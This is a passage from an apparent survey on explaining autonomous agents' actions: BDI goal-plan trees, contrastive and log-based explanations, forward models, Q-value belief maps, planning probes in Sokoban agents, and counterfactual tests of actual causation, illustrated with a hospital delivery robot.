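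For the nurse's question, this cuts the reasons from six to four. One of the four, that the footbridge is closed, has nothing to do with the ramp. It remains because the rule keeps the failed conditions of every branch at that choice, including branches the nurse didn't ask about.

If the nurse asks "why are you going to the lift?" without stating a foil, the algorithm finds every alternative the robot could have started instead. It keeps a reason if it would survive the filter for at least one of those alternatives. If she waits to ask until the robot is riding up, the algorithm finds no alternatives, because the robot made its choice when it set off for the lift.

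The filter only removes reasons, so a contrastive explanation can't be longer than the full one. To see how much shorter it is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the two explanations for each action and each possible foil. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and at most five branches at any goal, roughly matching the tree of a pancake-making robot from earlier research. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the saving kept increasing. Two ready-made trees from a programming competition also gave large reductions. (Winikoff tried the explanations on people too, with mixed results.)

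In one example that Winikoff wrote out in English, a rescue drone is flying to a depot to collect supplies. Its full explanation gives seven reasons, including that its battery isn't low and that nobody has sent a new request. The contrastive explanation gives two: "I am not holding the supplies, and I am not at the depot."

These results are only about the length of the explanations, and random trees with random conditions can't show whether the filter keeps the reasons that mattered. For the hospital robot, the filter removes an important reason, the goal of arriving by 10:00, because that goal lies above both routes. The robot prefers the lift only because of this deadline, so the nurse learns that the robot preferred the lift but not why.

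Winikoff points out that a programmer can record in the tree how each option affects things the agent values. "I preferred the lift" could then become "I preferred the lift because it is faster". This would help the nurse, though the programmer would have to know in advance that speed would matter.

### Explaining a particular run

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent can do, but during a run the agent may use the same plan many times with different beliefs. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore builds explanations from *plan instances*, which are the individual uses of a plan during the run, each marked with its time. Its rules for goals, beliefs and valuings are otherwise close to the ones above.

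The rules were tested on a cleaning robot that checks one location after another for rubbish. When asked why the robot picked up rubbish at step 2, the program returned eight reasons. One was that the robot believed at step 1 that there was no rubbish at its location, and another was that it believed at step 2 that there was. Without the times, these two reasons would seem to contradict each other. The robot's log was translated by hand for this test, so the result shows that the rules work on one short run, but does not yet show that the whole system works.

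The cleaning robot runs on Jason, which uses the first plan whose conditions hold. A Jason agent may therefore choose a plan because of its position in the order rather than because of a preference, so Winikoff and colleagues add valuings for Jason agents only if they have separate information about the agent's preferences. Their agents can also ask each other "why?", and the answer is empty if the log doesn't contain the action.

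They describe their explanations as faithful, meaning that they match what the agent actually did. An explanation can do this without being faithful in the stronger sense of citing what determined the agent's choice. For example, if the first-plan robot's explanation lists its deadline among its goals, the explanation matches the log, but the deadline had no influence on the robot's route.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the log to find out when the alternative became impossible. Their program takes an action and a foil and works in four steps:

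1. It finds the plan that produced the action.
2. It looks for a plan that contains the foil. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan that ran.
3. It lists what the foil's plan requires and the actual plan doesn't. If Pre(plan) is a plan's trigger together with its conditions, this list is Pre(foil's plan) − Pre(actual plan).
4. For each item on the list, it searches back from the moment of choice for the last event that made the item false.

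Suppose on another morning the robot learns at 9:47 that trolleys are blocking the ramp. The ramp plan requires a clear ramp and the lift plan doesn't, so the program finds the 9:47 entry. The robot can tell the nurse, "I took the lift because I learned at 9:47 that the ramp was blocked." Winikoff's method would also cite the blocked ramp, but it would not find the event that led the robot to believe the ramp was blocked.

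On the original morning, however, the ramp was clear, so the search finds no event that blocked it and the nurse gets no explanation. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when the agent could have used either plan, their method can't explain why the agent chose one over the other unless the log also records how it chooses.

The tests of Ex-Plan used three small programs: a domestic robot that orders beer because the fridge is empty, a cleaning robot that skips a crowded dining room, and a car that turns left to avoid traffic. In all three, something had blocked the foil, so the tests didn't cover the harder case in which nothing blocks it. The car's explanation also shows that the last relevant event may not be very informative. The car turned left because it no longer believed that "right" was its chosen route, which is almost the same as saying it had decided not to turn right. The traffic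 report that caused this change came one step earlier.

### Putting the reasons into words

The program now has a list such as "works(lift)" and "prefer(lift, ramp)", but the nurse needs a sentence. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary that pairs each expression in the program with an English phrase. Someone has to write a new dictionary for each application, and the English can be stiff, as when theirs turned "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2".

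Better phrasing doesn't help if the reasons themselves concern things the reader doesn't know about. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, therefore propose separate explanations for developers, designers and users. For the hospital robot, they might look like this:

| Level | Reader | Why did the robot take the lift? |
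|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | In cycle 11, the interpreter selected the plan take_lift for the event +!reach(ward) |
| Design | Designer | The robot formed the intention "take the lift" for the goal "reach the ward" |
| Domain | User | The lift was working and the medicine was due by 10:00 |

At each level, a program first turns the log into a *narrative*, a list of events in plain sentences. The reader picks an event and asks why it happened, and the explanation consists of the earlier events that caused it. In one example, a domestic robot refuses to bring its owner more beer because of a daily limit. The narrative for users has three lines, while the one for developers has twelve, including a line recording that the program has finished joining pieces of text together.

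The levels must also be consistent. If one event explains another for the designer, the matching events in the developer's narrative must be connected in the same way.

Yan and colleagues built a prototype for Jason agents and demonstrated it with the domestic robot. The prototype covers the implementation and design levels but not the domain level, which the nurse needs. To write for her, the program would need information about what matters on a hospital ward, which the robot's code doesn't contain. Yan and colleagues also chose to let whoever sets up each level define what it means for one event to cause another.

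### Deciding when to explain

So far, the robot has explained its actions only when the nurse asked. A robot that explained every action unprompted would soon annoy people, so Wang and colleagues designed an algorithm that picks out surprising actions. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that people expect to follow it. If its next action isn't in the set, the robot explains the action and then adds it to the set. It can keep separate sets for different people.

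Suppose the nurse expects the robot to drive to the ramp after picking up the medicine. The first time it turns towards the lift instead, it explains why. The next time it doesn't, because "drive to the lift" is now in the set. This seems sensible if the robot has the same reason every day. But if it took the lift on Monday because of a deadline and takes it on Tuesday because the ramp is blocked, it doesn't tell the nurse that the ramp is blocked.

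A second algorithm selects the content of the explanation. It gathers the conditions of the current plan and of the plans above it, then finds the next action that will change one of those conditions. For the kitchen robot that went to the dishwasher first, the explanation is that the door was closed and the robot intended to open it. This works well when the robot is removing an obstacle. The hospital robot's plan depends on a working lift, but no action in the plan changes whether the lift works, so the algorithm would list the rest of the plan instead.

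Wang and colleagues built both algorithms into a simulated household robot in Jason. They had not yet tried them on a physical robot.

### What the log leaves out

Better logging can fill some of the gaps. If the robot uses a rule to infer that the lift works from its indicator light, the log may record the change in the light but not the inferred belief. Davies and Esfandiari suggest logging inferred beliefs too, and AgentSpeaX can already work out the simple ones.

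Two other gaps are more serious. The log records that the lift plan's condition held and that the robot chose the plan, but it omits what the robot expected the plan to achieve and the predicted chances of arriving on time on which it based that choice.

Winikoff's tree lists the effects of each action, such as being at the lift after driving there. The algorithm uses these effects only to remove preconditions that an earlier action has already met, and they don't include how long a route takes or how often it fails. So the program can report that arriving by 10:00 was a goal above the action in the tree, but it has no basis for saying that the robot believed the lift was the better way to achieve it. To say that, it would need the forward model the robot used when it made the choice.

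The log also doesn't show whether a belief or goal made any difference to the agent's choice. On the morning when trolleys blocked the ramp, Ex-Plan gave the blockage as the robot's reason for taking the lift. The blockage did rule out the ramp, but the robot had a deadline and would have taken the lift even if the ramp had been clear. Similarly, nobody knows whether the robot would have used the footbridge if it had been open.

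An explanation that cites a goal is no more reliable than one that cites a belief. The robot that compares arrival times and the robot that takes the first plan can have the same goal above "drive to the lift" and the same log entries, so neither the tree nor the log shows which of them took the lift because of the deadline.

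## The forward models that an explanation by purpose requires

"I took the lift in order to arrive on time" depends on a prediction. The robot must have expected the lift to give it a better chance of arriving on time than its other options, or punctuality would have been no reason to prefer the lift. The *contribution* of an action A to a goal G puts a number on this:

contribution = P(G | s, A) − P(G | s, B)

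Here s is the situation as the agent sees it, and B is the alternative that makes G most likely. Both probabilities concern interventions, so the robot's past record on each route may not be enough to estimate them.

By the hospital robot's own estimates, the lift contributes 0.855 − 0.70 = 0.155 to arriving on time.

If the alternative is instead to stay at the pharmacy, where the chance is zero, the lift contributes 0.855 and the ramp would contribute 0.70. Both numbers are large, so the delivery explains well why the robot set off. But the nurse is asking about the ramp, so the relevant number for her is the difference between the two, 0.155.

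The formula also shows how much the explanation depends on the robot's confidence in the lift. If that confidence is p, the robot's chance of arriving on time by lift is 0.95p, which exceeds 0.70 only if p is above about 0.74. A robot that took the lift when it was only 70% sure of it either had some other reason or misjudged the odds.

A positive contribution doesn't prove that the goal was the reason. Taking the lift contributes far more to the robot's standing goal of recording the lift's noises than to punctuality, but the robot may have given the recordings no weight this morning. An agent can also knowingly make one of its goals less likely. If its battery is nearly flat, the robot might take the ramp to save energy and accept a lower chance of arriving on time.

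### Predicting the world, the robot and the nurse

A world model gives the chances of arriving by each route. A *decision model* predicts what the agent itself would choose given certain beliefs and goals, for example that the hospital robot would take the ramp if it had no deadline. The robot may also need decision models of *other agents*, such as the nurse or a porter. These are harder to build because the robot can't look up another agent's beliefs and goals in its own memory.

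| Question | Model needed | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| What are you taking the lift for? | World model | The chance of arriving on time by each route |
| What if you take the ramp? | World model | When the robot would arrive |
| Would you take the lift without a deadline? | Decision model | The robot's choice once the deadline is gone |
| Why can't you use the footbridge? | Decision model | Whether the robot would select that plan, and what stops it |
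| Why the lift and not the ramp? | World model and decision model | The difference between the routes, and whether it settled the choice |
| Will the porter clear the ramp if you wait? | Model of other agents | The porter's response |
| Does the nurse need an explanation? | Model of other agents | What she expected the robot to do |

Wang and colleagues' robot, which keeps a set of the actions that each person expects, has a very simple model of this last kind.

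One model often contains another. The decision model of a robot that compares arrival times has to include the robot's world model, because the robot's choice depends on its predictions. The decision model of the robot that always runs the first plan in its file needs only the order of the plans and their conditions. A world model of a busy corridor is not much use unless it also predicts what the people there will do.

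### Explaining a choice and explaining a result

Suppose again that the lift broke at 9:45 but its indicator light stayed on. The robot still gives the lift a 0.855 chance. In an accurate model, that chance is 0, so the lift's true contribution is 0 − 0.70 = −0.70.

The robot's own prediction explains why it took the lift, and the accurate prediction explains why the medicine was late. Using the accurate model to explain the robot's choice would suggest that it took the worse route for no reason. The robot's model gave a late delivery a probability of 14.5%, so using it to explain the delay would make the delay look like bad luck, when it was certain from the moment the robot set off for the lift.

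The robot therefore has to store the predictions it made when it chose. If it recalculates them at 10:20, it will use what it has since learned about the lift and get zero for the lift. One more log entry would be enough: "9:50, predicted chance of arriving on time: lift 0.855, ramp 0.70". But many agents don't make such predictions, so this wouldn't work for them.

### Looking ahead in a BDI agent

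The plan library of a classical BDI agent matches plans to goals, but it doesn't record how likely a plan is to succeed or how long it takes. The programmer predicted these when writing the plan. If such a robot tells the nurse that it took the lift to arrive on time, its explanation relies on the programmer's prediction.

*Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages* (Sardina, de Silva and Padgham, 2006) introduces CANPlan, a language designed to give BDI agents a general way to look ahead, which many BDI systems lacked. The programmer can mark points in the goal-plan tree where the agent should simulate its plans before acting on them.

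Each action needs a description of its effects. "Ride up", for example, might require the robot to be at the lift and the lift to be working. Its effects would be to add the fact "on the ward's floor" and delete "at the lift". The planner starts from the agent's current beliefs and uses the plans in the library to break the task down until only actions remain. It applies their effects in order, and if a later action is impossible, it goes back and tries another branch.

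Suppose taking the lift would leave the robot's battery too low to run the arm that hands over the medicine. An ordinary BDI agent checks that the lift works, sets off, and discovers the problem only when it reaches the ward, whereas a planning agent discovers it before leaving the pharmacy and takes the ramp. Looking ahead takes time, so it is most worthwhile where mistakes are hard to undo or where planning is much quicker than acting.

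The planning agent can also give a better explanation by citing an effect that it predicted, such as "The lift would have left me unable to hand over the medicine." But it predicts only whether such an effect will happen. On a morning when both routes work and the battery is full, the planner predicts that the robot will reach the ward by either route. The lift's contribution is then 1 − 1 = 0, which doesn't answer the nurse's question. The planner could answer it only if the descriptions of the actions also included travel times or probabilities.

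### Dry runs

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a way to explain why an agent will not do something. In their design, a BDI agent makes the decisions, and an "Explainer" receives all the information that the rest of the system collects. Their example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store and has to keep a set distance from the steel drums. When an inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", the Explainer has the agent process the instruction to go there as a dry run. The agent tries to select a plan using its usual reasoning, fails, and reports that it failed because the waypoint is too close to a drum.

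A dry run uses the agent as a decision model of itself. A separate model could be wrong about how the agent decides, but the agent's own code will make the same decision if it starts from the same beliefs. However, a dry run predicts only the agent's choice, not its outcome. The inspector learns that the rover would refuse to go to Waypoint X, given its present map, but if the map has a drum in the wrong place, the rover could still drive too close to it.

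The hospital robot has the same problem. A dry run would show that the robot can't select the footbridge plan because the footbridge is closed. It would also show that the robot could select the ramp plan, but the nurse would still not know when the medicine would have arrived.

Luckcuck and colleagues have described the design but not built it. They expect that programmers would have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle so that the Explainer can trigger it. The modified agent would also have to keep the pretended intentions separate from the real ones. To explain a past choice, it would have to use the log to restore the beliefs it held at the time.

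### Agents that already have a world model

Agents that plan by comparing predicted outcomes already have most of what a teleological explanation needs. Some learn their world model instead of getting it from a programmer. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of MuZero, which uses a model of its environment to search through possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted long-run consequences. An explainer can in principle read these predictions from the search that chose the action.

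Whether people can make sense of a forward model's predictions depends on the model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several kinds of model, including learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. If a robot has to reach a ward by ten, a model that generates video of the corridor doesn't output the robot's chance of arriving on time. The explainer would have to run the model many times for each route and count the runs in which the robot arrives by ten.

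A model also leaves things out. Suppose the ramp passes a room where patients are sleeping. If the robot's world model has no entry for sleeping patients, the robot can't have taken the lift in order to let them sleep, even if taking the lift had that effect.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research on language-model agents has concentrated almost entirely on the *policy*, the part that chooses actions, and has neglected world models. It presents a language model that predicts the next state of the text-based environments in which such agents work. The predictor can be separate from the agent, or a single model can both predict and act. This difference matters for explanation because a separate predictor could supply a convincing reason for an action without having had any part in choosing it. A single model has both abilities, though it may still act without using its predictions.

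### What a Q-value leaves out

Many learning agents have no explicit world model. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *model-free* agent learns which actions lead to high reward without being trained to predict the next state. Q-learning, a common model-free method, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Later rewards are usually discounted. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

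Suppose the hospital robot learned in this way, with a reward of 1 for arriving on time and no other rewards. If it learned perfectly, Q(lift) would be 0.855 and Q(ramp) would be 0.70, and the difference between them would be exactly the lift's contribution to the goal. If its designers also subtract 0.1 for the lift's extra energy use, Q(lift) falls to 0.755, which is also what the robot would learn if the lift had a 75.5% chance of being on time and no energy penalty. The robot still chooses its route by these values, but they no longer show what it expects to happen. A method by Juozapaitis and colleagues keeps a separate value for each type of reward, but those values still don't show which future states the rewards come from.

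Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that Q-values can leave the intended outcome undetermined. In their example, an agent first moves to one of two places, for no reward, and then chooses an exit. In each place, one exit gives a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-values don't show which of the two equally good routes the agent expects to follow.

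Yau and colleagues conclude that when an environment has several best policies, no method can recover the agent's intended outcomes after training, so the agent has to record them while it learns. Their proof covers only methods that have the Q-values and nothing else. Someone who also had a map of the environment could follow the highest Q-value at each step and, apart from ties, see where the agent would go. An outsider could also build a forward model from a record of the agent's behaviour, as policy graphs do. However, these methods predict the agent's behaviour rather than recover the outcomes it learned to expect, which are what Yau and colleagues want to know.

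Their remedy is a second table, H, which they call a belief map. For each situation and action, it stores how often the agent expects to visit every other situation and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. The agent updates both tables after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the best action there according to Q. The learning rate α controls the size of each update, and γ is the discount. The table 1(s, a) has a 1 at the current situation and action and 0 everywhere else. The two rules are the same except that the first adds up rewards and the second adds up visits.

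In the example with two places, the belief map for the first move towards one place has a 1 for that move, a 1 for the exit there that gives a reward of 2, and zeros elsewhere. The map for the other move has its 1s in different cells. Multiplying either map by the rewards gives 2, so the maps agree with the Q-values, and they also show how the two moves differ even though their Q-values are equal.

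Yau and colleagues prove that this agreement holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and each reward depends only on the current situation and action. The agent never consults the map H when it acts, but it builds H from the same experiences as the Q-values that decide its actions, so H is more than an after-the-fact rationalization.

Their blackjack experiment shows why the agent's own expectation matters. They compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it tended to stop too early. Its belief map contained these mistaken odds and therefore explains the behaviour. A simulation of the real game would have given the true odds, which make the behaviour hard to understand.

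In a game where a taxi picks up a passenger, subtracting the second-best move's belief map from the best move's produced contrastive explanations, which compare what the agent expected from each move. In one position, the difference showed two distinct routes of similar value. In another, it showed that the second-best move would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

The guarantee doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, where neural networks replace the tables, because the two networks start from random numbers and don't agree at the outset. The method also suits small problems best, since each map has an entry for every situation. Yau and colleagues suggest using human concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move as leading to a pinned knight.

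### Recovering a world model from behaviour

An agent that can reach many different goals reveals more about what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who sets such an agent enough goals and watches its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose lift doors open nine times in ten when the agent presses the button. Someone gives the agent a choice between two tasks:

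- Start with a green switch, and then have the doors open on *at most* 80 of the next 100 presses.
- Start with a red switch, and then have the doors open on *more than* 80 of them.

A competent agent starts with the red switch, because the second task is much more likely to succeed. If the threshold is 95, it starts with the green switch. The agent never states a transition probability, but its choice changes at a threshold of about 90, so we can infer that the doors open about 90% of the time.

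Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It must also achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

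|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The goals about the doors have 201 sub-goals, one for the switch and two for each press. With P = 0.9 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.03. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is still at most about 0.042. An agent with long-term goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment even if it often fails.

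A second theorem covers agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model. Even an agent with long-term goals, if it is imperfect, may not have learned about rare events; for example, it may know how often the lift doors stick but not what happens in a fire.

The assumption that the agent does reasonably well at *every* goal is strong. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated it, in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

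*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't always see the state of the world. The agent must now achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two switches every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each offering a choice between just two sequences, are enough for agents that don't randomise.

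In the extension to hidden states, an agent that can't see where it is could do as well as possible on the goals in this proof by choosing the right switch and then moving at random until the events happen. It might even achieve a goal without noticing. Moving at random is good enough because the goals have no time limit, and Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if speed matters. The hospital robot has a deadline and can't see inside the lift, so this theorem gives little assurance about it.

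A bigger limitation for explanations is that Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model but, as they make clear, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method also recovers how the world really behaves, whereas explaining a mistaken choice requires the agent's own, mistaken model. They can recover this too if they assume instead that the agent acts nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. But that assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what an explainer would like to find out.

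### Plans inside a model-free agent

Bush and colleagues looked for signs of planning inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a world model.

They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, its decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if it were still forming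 them.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and a pattern pointing along the long route at that route's first square. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. With random patterns of the same size, it did so in about 30%. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. This is good evidence that the decoded plans influence what the agent does.

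In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design in more detail and found that particular channels store the planned moves. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The weights between the channels extend a planned path from each square to the one where a move would lead. Walls produce negative signals that travel back along the path and cancel it, so that another path can replace it. The network has therefore learned part of a world model, including where moves lead and which moves are impossible.

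The agent tends to take shorter routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its planning channels don't represent the length of a path. The network extends all its paths at the same speed, so a short path usually connects a box to a target first, and the network selects it. Each step in training reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so saving steps explains why training produced this mechanism, much as punctuality explains why a programmer might put the lift plan first. Saying that the agent takes the short route in order to save steps could wrongly suggest that it compares the lengths and picks the smaller one.

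These findings are compatible with Yau and colleagues' proof because they start from different information. The proof concerns Q-values, each of which is one number about one task. Richens and colleagues' result requires an agent that accepts many different goals, and an ordinary Q-learner trained on the game with two places can't take "go to the exit with a reward of 1" as an instruction. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues examine the network's internal activity, which contains much more information than the values it outputs.

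The methods also recover different information. Predicting which of two equally good routes the agent will take requires a decision model, or a plan that someone can read before the agent moves, because even a complete map of the two places would not show which route the agent will choose.

### Wrong predictions and unused ones

Small errors in a world model can add up over a long plan. Suppose the trip by a working lift has five stages, and the robot's model gives each a 99% chance of going to schedule. The chance that all five do is then 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. If the true figure for each stage is 95%, the chance for the whole trip is only 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the lift works gives 0.696, which is slightly worse than the ramp, so an error of four percentage points per stage is enough to eliminate the lift's advantage.

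Richens and colleagues' bound applies to predictions one step ahead, so it doesn't rule out this drift. Agents can limit the drift by observing where they are and predicting again from there. The robot's explanation of its *choice* is still correct, because the robot did expect the lift to be better. But an explainer that has to reconstruct that expectation with its own model can easily get the sign of the difference wrong when the real margin is small.

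A forward model can also be accurate but play no part in the robot's choice. Suppose an engineer attaches a good simulator to the robot that always runs the first plan in its file. Asked why it took the lift, the robot runs the simulator and replies that the lift had an 85.5% chance of arriving on time and the ramp only 70%. Both figures are right, but the robot took the lift because that plan came first, and it would have done so even if the simulator had given the ramp better odds. A language model that composes reasons for another program's actions could also give accurate reasons that had no effect on the choice.

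Even a prediction found inside the agent may not affect its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues compared interventions based on linear probes with direct interventions on the channels. For the player's own movements, the probe-based interventions changed the agent's next action in 20.7% of cases and the channel interventions in 53.2%. The researchers think this is because the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan. For the same reason, the hospital robot's log should take the figures "lift 0.855, ramp 0.70" from the comparison that chose the route, not from a second calculation that agrees with it.

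## Interventions that test whether a belief or goal caused the action

A programmer can test whether the deadline caused the robot to take the lift, which a log can't show. She restores the program to the state it was in when it chose, changes one belief or goal, and lets it choose again. If the action changes, that belief or goal made a difference to the original choice.

### Running the decision again

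For the hospital robot, the test goes like this:

1. Load the beliefs, goals and plans that the robot had at 9:50. Disconnect the program from the wheels and sensors, so that nothing moves and no new information comes in.
2. Run the decision with nothing changed. The robot should choose the lift again. If it doesn't, the restored state lacks something that mattered.
3. Set one belief or goal to a new value.
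4. Run the decision again and compare the two choices.

The table gives the results for the robot that compares arrival times and the robot that always runs the first usable plan in its file. Suppose the second robot treats the lift as working whenever its confidence that the lift works is above one half.

| What the programmer sets | Chance of arriving on time by lift | By ramp | Robot that compares | First-plan robot |
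|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.855 | 0.70 | Lift | Lift |
| Confidence in the lift = 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lift | Lift |
| Confidence in the lift = 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.70 | Ramp | Lift |
| Confidence in the lift = 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Ramp | Ramp |
| No deadline | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Ramp | Lift |

The comparing robot switches to the ramp when its confidence in the lift falls below about 0.74. A programmer who tested only a confidence of 0.80 would have seen no change and might have concluded that confidence played no part. If she looks for the switching point, the robot can give the nurse a more useful answer: "I would have taken the ramp if I had been less than 74% sure of the lift."

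Both robots take the ramp if they are certain the lift is broken, so believing that the lift works was a cause of both robots' choice to take it. Removing the deadline, however, makes only the comparing robot switch to the ramp. This supports "I took the lift in order to arrive on time" as an explanation of that robot's choice, and shows that it is false for the first-plan robot.

The programmer has to remove the deadline but keep the delivery, because a robot with nothing to deliver would stay at the pharmacy. If the program chooses partly at random, a single rerun proves little, so she has to run each version many times and compare how often the robot takes the lift.

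Such interventions give a programmer an answer to Davidson's challenge, which was to separate the reason an agent acted on from one it merely had. Suppose the robot took the lift this morning and gave no weight to its standing goal of recording the lift's noises. It would still take the lift if that goal were deleted, but not if the deadline were deleted. The robot therefore acted on the deadline, provided that the deadline affected its choice through the comparison of arrival times and not by overloading the planner.

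### An early system for a simulated fighter pilot

Researchers have been automating this test for more than thirty years. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, the user picked a statement such as "I started using my weapons" from a summary and asked why.

Debrief rebuilt the pilot's state at that moment and checked that the pilot would make the same decision again. It then removed facts from the state one at a time and reran the decision. If the pilot chose a different action, the missing fact was significant. Where a fact was made up of several others, such as everything the pilot knew about the enemy aircraft, Debrief tested those in the same way.

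The question about weapons needed seven reruns. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five identified the relevant facts about it, including that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed the pilot to attack. According to the answer, the pilot might also have flown towards the aircraft and closed the distance if the situation had been slightly different.

Debrief saved what it learned from each rerun as a rule, so it needed fewer reruns for similar questions later. It could describe or explain 66 types of event. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried it during development and found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, though Johnson gives no scores. The pilots often wanted to know why the simulated pilot believed what it did, so Johnson added a type of question that asks this.

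In the weapons example, Debrief removed facts about the situation but kept the task of intercepting the aircraft. It therefore tested the pilot's beliefs but not the pilot's purpose. To test the purpose, it would have had to change the task.

### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

The robot infers from the indicator light that the lift works, and it uses its confidence in the lift to predict its chance of arriving on time. Suppose the programmer lowers the confidence to 0.50, but the program still chooses using its stored prediction of 0.855. The robot takes the lift again, and she wrongly concludes that its confidence didn't matter. She has to make the program recompute everything that depends on the changed belief. The prediction then falls to 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, and the robot takes the ramp.

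A deleted belief can also come back. If she deletes the belief that the lift works, the program may check the light, which is still on, and infer the belief again before it chooses. Johnson ran into this problem with Debrief. The simulated pilot often inferred a deleted fact again, so Debrief had to check each rerun for facts that reappeared.

The do-operator is useful for both problems. For the robot, applying it means switching off the rule that reads the light and then recomputing the predictions.

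Editing may also put the program in a state it was never built to handle. A robot that believes the lift is broken while the lift's light is on might run an error routine and drive to its charging station. This change in action would not show why the robot took the lift. Debrief had to distinguish such failures from ordinary pauses in the simulated pilot's reasoning.

Reasons that depend on missing information are even harder to test. A robot might take the ramp because it has no record of any trolleys there, and a program that tests reasons by deleting facts would have no fact to delete. Debrief could miss such reasons because the learning mechanism it relied on couldn't always trace them. Programmers can avoid this problem by storing an explicit value, such as "unknown", wherever information is missing.

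### Two reasons that are each enough

Suppose the maintenance team now needs its recordings urgently. The robot takes the lift if it has a deadline *or* if the team needs recordings, and otherwise it takes the ramp. This morning both conditions are true.

| Deadline? | Recordings needed? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Lift (what happened) |
| No | Yes | Lift |
| Yes | No | Lift |
| No | No | Ramp |

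The robot still takes the lift if a programmer removes only the deadline or only the need for recordings. Removing one goal at a time therefore shows no effect from either, although the robot would have taken the ramp if both had been removed. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of one particular event, that deals with such cases. As Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, summarises it, they ask what would have happened without the supposed cause, but only under carefully chosen contingencies that suspend some of the model's mechanisms. In their 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

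1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There are some other variables W, a setting w′ for them, and a different value x′ for X, such that:
   - (a) with X = x′ and W = w′, the outcome doesn't occur;
   - (b) with X = x, it still occurs, even if only some of W are set to w′ and any of the remaining variables are held at the values they actually had.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a group of variables, no smaller group would meet the other conditions.

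To test the deadline, let W be the need for recordings and set it to "no". In the bottom two rows of the table, which cover this case, the robot takes the lift with a deadline and the ramp without one. The deadline is therefore an actual cause of taking the lift, and by the same reasoning so is the need for recordings. If the program ignored recordings, the need for them would not be a cause, because it would not affect the robot's choice under any setting of the other variables. The definition therefore distinguishes a robot that acts on both reasons from a robot that acts on only one of them, which the simple test can't always do.

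Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that the other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the two goals together are the cause, and neither is a cause by itself. The difference hardly matters to the nurse, who would learn most from hearing that the robot had a deadline and a request for recordings, and that either would have been enough.

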